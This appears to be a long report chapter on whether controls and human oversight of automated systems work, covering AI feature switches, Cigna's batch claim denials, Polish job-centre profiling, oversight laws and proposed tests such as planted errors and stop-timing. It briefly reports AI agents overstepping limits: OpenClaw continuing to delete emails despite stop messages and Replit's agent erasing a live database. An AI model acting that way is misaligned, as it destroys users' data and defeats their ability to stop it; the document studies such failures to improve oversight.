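Mozilla's switch is much clearer than Google's, but its scope is still hard to fit in a short label. According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, the controls covered five features at launch: translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggestions for grouping tabs, link previews and a sidebar chatbot. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* says they focus on newer features. They aren't aimed at the traditional machine learning that browsers have long used to classify, rank or personalise things.

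A switch that blocks "AI" will therefore block less than someone who objects to all machine learning might expect. It will also remove translation, which someone who only dislikes chatbots and generated text may want to keep. Enzor-DeMeo reports that most people found features like translation useful and were more likely to turn off those closer to generative AI. He concludes that "AI" has no agreed definition. No single switch can satisfy both groups, so users depend largely on the separate controls and the published list to understand what is covered.

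The controls also cover only Firefox's own features. If a search engine includes an AI answer in its results, that answer is part of a website, so the browser's switch doesn't remove it. In June 2026, Microsoft introduced a separate extension that hides Copilot's AI answers in its search engine, Bing, according to *Microsoft's search lead unveils a Bing 'kill switch' for Copilot AI answers* (Okemwa, 2026). The extension's scope is narrow but clear, since a search page either has a Copilot answer or doesn't. However, people have to find and install it, and the term "kill switch" overstates its scope because it affects only one company's search results.

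Copilot also appears in Microsoft's Office apps, where it has other switches. Morgan, in *How to remove AI from your life*, explains that people with personal accounts can turn it off, but must do so separately in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and on each device. People with work or school accounts may not see the option at all. One person who asked the consumer group Which? for help had just bought a laptop and wanted nothing to do with AI. Even if every switch worked perfectly, that person would still have to find many of them.

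## Human sign-off on automated decisions about people

A professional who signs off on an automated decision controls what happens to somebody else, unlike a user who switches off Copilot in Word for themselves. The professional may be a doctor working for an insurer, a job centre clerk or a recruiter with a ranked list of applicants. Each can usually accept or override the system's suggestion, which is supposed to protect the patient, jobseeker or applicant. It does so only if the professional has the time, information and authority to disagree, and some incentive to do so.

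### 1.2 seconds per claim

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurance plan, which Cigna managed, refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's doctors signed the denial letter. According to internal records that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum, the same doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month of 2022.

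Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis. Mismatches went to Cigna's doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who estimated that 50 denials took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

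The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Cigna's own target for another kind of case, requests for approval before treatment, was four minutes, according to reporting republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. At that pace, the claims would have taken more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, so even a conscientious doctor could not have reviewed them properly in two months.

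The doctors also lacked the information and incentives to review claims carefully. Two of them told ProPublica that the claims left out even basic details such as the patient's race and gender. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. The company added one nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials and save about $2.4 million a year.

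Cigna disputes this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PXDX, and calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says the system was designed to speed up approvals, and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they agreed to a denial. This defence has some merit. If a plan doesn't cover a test for a particular diagnosis, a list can apply that rule as well as a doctor can. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and it misleads patients who think it means a doctor considered their case.

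Van Terheyden's appeals show how much the outcome depends on the reviewer's situation. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Then an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid for it.

Few patients get that far. Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PXDX denial. In a letter to the company, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited figures for denials of advance approval, about 80% of which reviewers had overturned, according to ProPublica. If PXDX appeals succeeded as often, patients would win four cases out of every 100 denials, and nobody would look again at the other 95. (The 80% can't tell us how many of those 95 were wrong, because people with stronger cases are probably more likely to appeal.)

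In March 2025, a federal court in California let some of the patients' claims proceed. One relies on a state law that requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide what is medically necessary. In August 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence and asked for about two more weeks, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial was then scheduled for November 2027. It's unclear from the filing whether Cigna still uses PXDX.

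### Three profiles for the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A clerk entered the person's answers to a set of questions, one of which asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and had 22 possible answers. The program turned the answers into a score and the score into a profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

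Officially, the program's profiles of people were only advice, and the clerks could change any they disagreed with. They did so in well under 1% of cases.

As with the approval rates for coding agents, a low override rate doesn't prove that the clerks were careless. It also wouldn't count any clerk who got round the program by entering answers that led to a different profile. But HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, so the clerks had limited practical authority to use the override. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived the unemployed of a right of appeal, so they couldn't easily challenge the result either.

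The system ended for reasons other than its empty human sign-off. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that the profiling violated data protection standards, and a later government withdrew it.

### Green's case against requiring oversight

Laws often respond to such cases by requiring more human oversight. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies of this kind and concluded that they make matters worse. The argument runs as follows:

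1. Governments want algorithms because they promise accuracy and consistency, but algorithms can also be wrong, biased or too rigid for unusual cases.
2. Policymakers therefore allow an algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions. This protects the public only if that person can recognise a bad decision and improve it.
3. People can't do this reliably.
4. The requirement therefore makes a flawed algorithm look safe without making it safe.
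5. It also shifts the blame for any harm from the officials and companies who chose the algorithm to the worker who used it.

Most of this argument depends on the claim that people can't reliably correct an algorithm. Part of Green's evidence is automation bias, in which a person may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or may follow its bad advice despite evidence against it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust bad advice more.

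People also override algorithms when they shouldn't. American judges often detain defendants whom a risk assessment recommended for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Because of such mistakes, a reviewer can catch many errors and still make the results worse. Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those but also overturns 45 (5%) of the 900 correct decisions, leaving 105 wrong. The reviewer's override rate is 8.5%, which looks much better than the Polish clerks' rate. Yet under some official guidance, frequent agreement with an algorithm counts as a sign that a decision is really automated, which could encourage reviewers to disagree for show.

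Green's best example of a false reassurance is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and the court's reassurance doesn't apply to those. The court may have meant only that no sentence should rest on the score alone, which is consistent with letting the score change some sentences, but someone would still have to check that it improves the ones it changes.

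Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it, rather than leave decisions to algorithms alone. This also relies on fallible people, but they would judge evidence about a whole system, with more time than a clerk has for one case.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in three stages:

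1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people acted as applicants for jobs or loans. They added up numbers for five minutes, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with details such as education and income. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
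3. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one.

The researchers told the professionals in the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. They still followed the generic models as much as the other group followed the fair ones.

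Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. When they used the fair models, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. When they used the generic models, they discriminated against women and Italians, so human oversight didn't stop the models' bias from affecting the applicants.

Reviewers can apparently pass on a system's bias even when they ignore much of its advice. When the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. They also say that people overrode the fair models to suit their own preferences, but those preferences influenced choices about as much with AI as without it.

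The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whether it was the fair or the generic version, so they had no financial reason to resist discrimination. This incentive may be realistic, since the 13 participants in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests ahead of their own views about fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance and continuous monitoring of the results.

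Tasks such as adding numbers aren't much like a real job. But the participants were experienced professionals with a working override, a warning and no obligation to agree with the AI, and few people who oversee hiring software will have much more than that.

### What reviewers do catch

People do sometimes catch automated errors, though not reliably. Green cites an evaluation of a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect and abuse to investigate. The staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code, and the outside doctor was right about van Terheyden's blood test.

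A reviewer who misses most errors can still be worth having. If the reviewer in the earlier example had wrongly overturned only 1% of the correct decisions instead of 5%, total errors would have fallen from 100 to 69. Some errors also matter more than others, so a few unnecessary investigations might be acceptable if the reviewer finds one more child in danger. Green's evidence is therefore a strong reason to measure what reviewers do before relying on them, but a weaker reason to assume that they do no good.

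Better working conditions might also help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. They wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI decides, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other reviewers.

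Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The assistant chatted with 159 statistics students, and each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers then changed the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a way to share examples gave them a sense of community.

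The tutors remained unsure that their comments mattered, with good reason, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first and the researchers used it to update the assistant only once. The organisation has to give reviewers influence, because a better screen can't. Neither study was designed to measure whether reviewers caught more errors, so they suggest ways to improve oversight but don't refute Green.

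### Who takes the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the problem Green describes with blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

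Green describes what looks like an example in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that made the system blamed its users. The police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The two officers probably deserved some of the blame, since the match was clearly wrong. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and front-line officers hadn't decided to buy it.

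Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible operators themselves feel in *Don't blame me*, an experiment with simulated drones. They asked 274 people to watch videos from ten flights of a self-flying delivery drone. Something went wrong in each flight, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions on the screen or reject them all. Depending on their group, participants could select all six actions, or only four, two or one because an AI system had greyed out some of the unsafe ones. In the last flight, the drone crashed whatever they did.

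People with a single option felt less morally responsible for the crash than people in the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and knew less about the situation. Having two options was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, and four or six added nothing measurable. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, so the right to refuse doesn't seem to have felt like much of a choice. (The paper is inconsistent about the AI. Its abstract reports no change in how responsible participants thought the AI was, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.)

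People with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine flights, because the AI had left them only the correct one. People with two or more options did no better than those who had all six, so in this experiment the AI's help made the flights safer only when it left the human with no real choice. If that holds elsewhere, a company has to decide whether it wants a person there to improve the result or to take responsibility for it.

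The study measured only how participants judged themselves and others involved in the flight. In a moral crumple zone, the public, an employer or a court assigns the blame, and the operator's own feelings may matter little. The result also suggests that a designer could make operators feel responsible by adding a second, useless option. Faas and colleagues warn against this, and Sterz and colleagues' account of pseudo-options explains why it would be unfair.

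### What counts as human involvement

Several laws try to separate real human involvement from a signature:

| Rule | What it asks | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| EU and GDPR Article 22 | Did a person genuinely take part in the decision? | The EU generally prohibits the decision if it has serious effects, with some exceptions |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Was there "meaningful human involvement"? | The organisation must provide safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data |
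| California's privacy regulations | Does the reviewer understand the output, review it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision? | Rules on automated decisions apply, including duties to inform people |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can people effectively oversee the system while it is in use? | The high-risk system doesn't meet the Act's requirements |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. European regulators have rejected a literal reading, which would let a company avoid the article by adding a person who clicks "approve". Their guidance says that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture".

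The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same view in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The appeal court found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a translation by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. It also held that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound, an EU agency.

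That October, a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties in the dispute over transparency, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). In a newer collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch foundation argues that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention.

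Human sign-off may come too late to help, even if it is sincere. As Baum and Laux note, the EU's highest court has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A bank clerk who later takes the score at face value may not count as human involvement in that decision.

The UK wrote the word "meaningful" into its law in 2025, and requires organisations to consider how far a decision relied on profiling. But it also now allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, if people can contest them and ask for human intervention. This is more honest than a fake review, because nobody has to pretend a person made the decision. The weakness is that people have to ask for intervention, and Green objects that many won't have the knowledge or means to do so. Cigna's estimate of a 5% appeal rate suggests this is a serious problem.

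California's definition is the most specific. A reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. If Cigna's doctors worked as ProPublica described, they would fail this test because they analysed nothing beyond the mismatch. The Polish clerks would be harder to judge because they had formal authority, but the rules made it difficult to use.

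Baum and Laux explain that people widely read the GDPR's Article 22 as requiring an approval gate, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who is prepared and able to correct the system. A doctor's routine signature on every denial provides only the approval gate. The AI Act requires designers to let overseers understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and to help them stay aware of automation bias. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that this awareness may not be enough.

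Those recruiters and lenders would probably have passed California's test. They knew what the AI's grades meant, could see the applicants' details and were free to choose either person, yet the biased models changed who got the job or the loan. The AI Act comes closest to addressing this, because it requires oversight to be effective and not merely possible. However, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

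## What the cases share, and tests that tell real controls from cosmetic ones

A law can require human oversight to be effective, but somebody then has to find out whether it is. The same goes for whatever a slider or a stop command promises. The seven cases failed in seven different places:

| Control | Where it fails | Example | Can the user see the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed slider | No effect | Satisfaction with a fake and a working slider differed by at most 0.13 points | No |
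| "Not interested" button | Small or short-lived effect | YouTube's button prevented 11% of bad recommendations | Partly |
| Approval prompt | No attention | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Rarely before the damage |
| Stop command | Too late | Three messages failed to stop OpenClaw's deletions | Yes, almost at once |
| Driver's controls | Wrong belief about the mode | Five of 16 drivers wrongly let go of the wheel | Often only when the car doesn't react |
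| Privacy switch | Narrow scope | About 98 million people had Google's setting off | No |
| Human sign-off | No authority | Polish clerks changed well under 1% of profiles | The jobseeker sees only the result |

The table simplifies the cases a little. For example, Cigna's doctors lacked time as well as incentives, and many YouTube users never found the button.

The cases differ most in whether the user can see that the control failed. Summer Yue knew within minutes that her messages weren't stopping OpenClaw, and its developers soon added the phrases she had tried. Google's setting left data collection unchanged for more than eight years, and nobody could have discovered this by turning it on or off. Publicity partly explains why OpenClaw's developers responded so quickly, but users have to notice a failure before they can publicise it.

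In other cases users see only some of the evidence. Someone who clicks "Not interested" notices the unwanted videos that still arrive, but not the ones the button prevented. A programmer who approves a bad command may notice nothing until they find that a file is missing. A company that waits for complaints will therefore probably fix its stop commands long before its privacy switches.

Seven tests, one for each row of the table, can find failures that users miss. Researchers have used four of them: comparing a control with a disconnected copy, checking whether its effect lasts, planting errors, and comparing results with and without a human. The other three (timing a stop against the damage, asking users about the mode in the middle of a task, and checking a label against the logs) are proposals based on ideas from the earlier cases. The pass marks are also proposals. Testers should write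 down the pass mark before they see the results, because almost any result can look good enough afterwards.

### Compare the control with a disconnected copy

A company can test a control by randomly giving some users the real one and others a copy that looks the same but does nothing. Mozilla's experiment worked this way, with a control group whose button sent no signal to YouTube.

A test of a control should measure the effect its label describes. Both of Hsu and colleagues' sliders would pass a satisfaction survey, but counting the popular posts in each feed would show which one is fake.

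For a button that promises fewer videos of some kind, a reasonable pass mark might be half as many as with the copy. YouTube's "Not interested" button would fail with a reduction of 11%, and "Don't recommend channel" would narrowly fail with 43%. But simulated users cut an unwanted topic by 88% with up to 40 clicks, so the company also has to set the number of clicks in advance, and should choose a number that ordinary people would plausibly reach.

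Giving people a disconnected copy of a control deceives them. That seems tolerable for a short trial of a feed slider, but nobody should get a disconnected stop button outside a simulator.

### Check whether the effect lasts

A control can pass a test and fail days later, so testers should repeat the measurement after a restart, an update, a month and some ordinary use. Kaplan and colleagues did a version of this when they resumed watching an unwanted topic on their TikTok accounts, and the topic returned in five of 15 runs.

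The maker first has to say how long a choice should last. A sensible standard is that a setting never changes unless the user deliberately changes it, and keeps at least 80% of its original effect after 30 days. Meta's feed without profiling would have failed this test because the choice reset when the user reopened the app.

The same test works for instructions to an agent, such as the rule that OpenClaw may have lost when it condensed Yue's conversation. A developer could give the agent a rule, fill its context window with harmless material and check whether the agent still follows it.

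### Plant seeded errors

This test must measure both the share of planted errors that people catch and the share of sound requests that they wrongly refuse. A starting threshold might be catching at least 80% of the errors and refusing at most 5% of the sound requests. The testers who approved six out of seven dangerous commands would have fallen far short of the 80% threshold.

The people in the test should resemble the people who will use the product. Dissanayake and colleagues studied silent defects in an agent's code and found that beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company that tested its approval prompts on its own engineers could therefore greatly overestimate how well they work for less skilled users.

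Measures that are easier to collect don't seem to be good substitutes. Programmers typed at about the same speed whether they resolved a defect or missed it. When they resolved it, they spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure either.

If reviewers miss the planted errors, Gaube and colleagues suggest three questions to help find out why. Did the reviewers have the right information, did they notice it, and did they interpret it correctly? A prompt that hides which files a command will delete doesn't give reviewers the right information, and training them won't fix that.

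### Poor judgement or reluctance to refuse?

A reviewer who refuses every request catches every error and is useless. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, deals with this by counting two things. A hit is a correct refusal of a bad request, and a false alarm is a refusal of a sound one. Together they give a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

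d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. According to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), d′ is the distance between the average signal and the average noise. Here, the signal is bad requests and the noise is sound ones, both as they appear to the reviewer. If d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell them apart.

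For an illustration, take the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused as the hits. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of all permission prompts, and this can stand in for the false alarms:

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

That is poor, though better than guessing. It also suggests that telling people to be more suspicious wouldn't help much. With the same d′ and no bias towards approving or refusing, a reviewer would catch about 65% of the dangerous commands but also refuse about 35% of the safe ones, which few programmers would tolerate for long.

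But the two percentages come from different groups of people, and ordinary users may have been right to reject some of the prompts. The testers' d′ was about 1.2 if their actual false alarm rate was 1%, but only about 0.2 if it was 10%. A proper test has to record the hit rate and the false alarm rate for the same people.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but this drop is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. If testers refused 3% of sound prompts throughout, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, meaning they got worse at telling good commands from bad. If their refusals of sound prompts fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at about 0.9 and they only became more reluctant to refuse. Clearer prompts might help with poor judgement, but reluctant testers need fewer prompts or a better reason to refuse.

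*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as overseers, notes that a change in accuracy is just as ambiguous. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that the usual scores for people who work with AI, their accuracy and how often they agree with it, do not reveal such a shift.

### How many planted errors are enough?

If a reviewer catches all 14 planted errors, the result supports a catch rate above 80% at 95% confidence. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would catch all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). Catching 13 out of 13 would fall just short of that confidence level, because a reviewer with an 80% catch rate would do so 5.5% of the time.

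Stricter claims need far more evidence. To show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a reviewer has to catch 299 errors in a row, because a reviewer who misses 1% of errors would have just under a 5% chance of doing that (0.99²⁹⁹).

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Errors needed with no miss | Errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Catch rate above 95% | 59 | 93 |
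| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Good reviewers will also often fail a short test that allows no misses. Someone who catches 90% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 14 in a row (0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23). It's fairer to plant more errors and allow a few misses, as long as the number allowed is set before anyone sees the results.

If one prompt in 50 contains a planted error, testing 299 errors takes about 15,000 prompts. A company could collect those from many users in a day, but the result would describe its users as a group, and some of them might still approve everything.

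Comparing outcomes with and without a control can take even more data when the effect is small. For the hypothetical lift button with a ΔP of two percentage points, a researcher would need roughly 3,800 presses and 3,800 waits without pressing to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix is to replace a perfect score on N trials with 1 − 1/(2N), so 14 out of 14 counts as 96.4%.

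### Planted threats at airports

Airports already plant errors routinely. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to flag the weapon and then learns that it was fake.

The European Union (2015) rules, since amended, cover several ways such a test can go wrong. The system must give no hint that a fake threat is coming. It must tell screeners the result after each fake threat, including any they missed, and keep each person's results for at least 12 months. An official authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date. At many airports, screeners who catch too few fake threats must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work.

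At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats on average. This probably overstates how many real ones they would catch, because screeners could learn to look for bad fakes instead of weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray and 8% when it appeared in a bag. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners, though that figure comes from a different test and isn't directly comparable with the 88% catch rate.

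American airports use planted images too, and local managers check the scores every month. But according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditors, nearly 14% of airports sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) no results in one year. At some of these airports, software problems had kept the planted images switched off on new X-ray machines.

TSA also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. When an outside contractor took over the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had with local testers. TSA officials suspected that the earlier tests hadn't stayed secret, and several airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The agency has since taken steps to improve its covert testing, according to a later GAO report with the same main title, *Aviation Security*.

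A software company that plants dangerous commands could easily repeat these mistakes. The planted commands might look odd, some versions of the product might never show them, and the team responsible for the prompts might run the test.

### Compare time to harm with time to stop

A stop command has to take effect before the damage is done. The test measures how long a faulty agent takes to do something irreversible, and how long users take to notice the problem, decide to act and make the stop work. The users shouldn't know when the fault is coming, because they would react faster than they would in normal use. They should also have to find the stop themselves. A few testers typing whatever came naturally would have revealed that the command "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't work on OpenClaw.

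Average stopping times are misleading. Suppose an agent needs 50 seconds to empty an inbox. Four users in five stop it after 30 seconds, and the fifth takes 70. The average is 38 seconds, which looks safe, but a fifth of the users lose their entire inbox. For them, the stop control is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

A better standard is that at least 95% of users stop the agent before it has done more than a stated amount of damage, such as deleting ten emails. Showing this takes 59 trials without a failure. If the agent deletes two emails a second, users have five seconds to stop it, which hardly anyone could do reliably from a phone. To pass, the maker would have to slow the deletions or add an undo. The setup in which Replit's agent could erase a live database with one command would also have failed this test.

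### Ask users which mode is active

An experimenter can test for mode confusion by interrupting the task at an unpredictable moment and asking which mode the system is in, what it will do next, and what the user has to do. The last two questions matter because a user can guess the mode's name, or may know it without knowing what follows from it. For cars, the test should be run in a simulator or on an empty test track. The answers also help with Plum and Shi's problem of telling confused drivers from those who knowingly take a risk.

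Overestimating what the car will do is much more dangerous than holding the wheel needlessly, because a driver who expects the car to brake when it won't may crash. The pass mark could require 95% correct answers overall and fewer than 1% dangerous mistakes. Two of the 16 drivers in Gothenburg expected the car to return to Level 2 when it had returned to manual driving, so their car would almost certainly have failed.

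Coding agents need the same test, since some Claude Code users may still believe that it waits for their approval by default. Asking the question will make people more wary, so each person should be asked only once or twice.

### Compare the label with the logs

In this test, the maker shows people a switch exactly as it appears in the product and asks what will stop if they turn it off. Someone then turns it off on a test device and records what the app sends and what the company's servers store. Comparing people's answers with these records can reveal the mismatches that Hsu and colleagues want auditors to look for.

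The questionnaire should include a few things that no reasonable person would expect the switch to affect, to identify people who tick every box. Once these people are accounted for, a fair pass mark is that no more than one user in 20 expects a protection that, according to the logs, the switch doesn't provide.

Google's setting would very probably have failed, because Google employees had warned that it confused people. A retest of the page with Google's new statement would have to include people who don't read the top of the page.

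The method also works for safety tools. Parents could say whether they expect Instagram to block a message from an adult their child has written to first. If many wrongly said yes, Instagram should explain the exception better.

### Compare outcomes with and without the human

The test for a sign-off is whether decisions are better with the human than without. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so counting overrides isn't enough. They describe three increasingly demanding goals for the human: taking over when the system fails, also catching its errors, and working with it to do better than either would alone.

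The pass mark depends on which goal the organisation claims to meet. At a minimum, decisions made with human involvement should contain fewer serious errors than the system's decisions alone, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The recruiters and lenders who followed a biased model would have failed this test if discrimination counted as a serious error.

An organisation can save the system's recommendation and the human's decision in each case, then have independent experts judge both without knowing which is which. This avoids the unethical experiment of leaving real patients to an algorithm. If Cigna had run this comparison on a sample of its denials, using the patients' full records, it would have known how many denials its doctors had corrected and how many they should have corrected.

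This comparison still wouldn't show why a reviewer agreed with the system. Polish clerks who thought a profile was right and those who thought changing it was too much trouble produced the same record. One solution is to ask reviewers to note privately what they would decide if the choice were entirely theirs. If their notes differed greatly from their official decisions, that would suggest they lacked authority.

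Comparing people who happen to use different modes, as Anthropic did with real Claude Code sessions, gives much weaker evidence. Anthropic's method of grading harm is still worth copying. A model scored the severity of each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleted rows in a live database, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

### Objections to the tests

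A reviewer who catches most planted errors may still miss many real ones, because planted errors are usually much more common and people are worse at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

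*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average shift may be overstated. This suggests that d′ carries over to real use better than a catch rate does. For example, a reviewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. If the reviewer became more reluctant to refuse, hits could drop to 50% and false alarms to 2% with the same d′.

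The simplest remedy is to plant errors rarely. Anthropic planted one command per session and got its data by testing over a thousand people. Immediate feedback also needs care, because Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result after every trial made the shift larger.

Planting errors can improve performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. They found 74.4% of the real targets when the researchers mixed in planted ones, compared with 68.7% otherwise, but the gain was reliable only for the letter that made up most of the planted targets. If a company always plants file deletions, its users may get better at noticing those but not at noticing leaked passwords.

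An apparent improvement can also come from reviewers simply becoming more willing to flag things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planting targets with having two people read each image. In the more realistic simulation, planting raised both hits and false alarms and left sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, about the same. A company that published only its hits could have called this a success.

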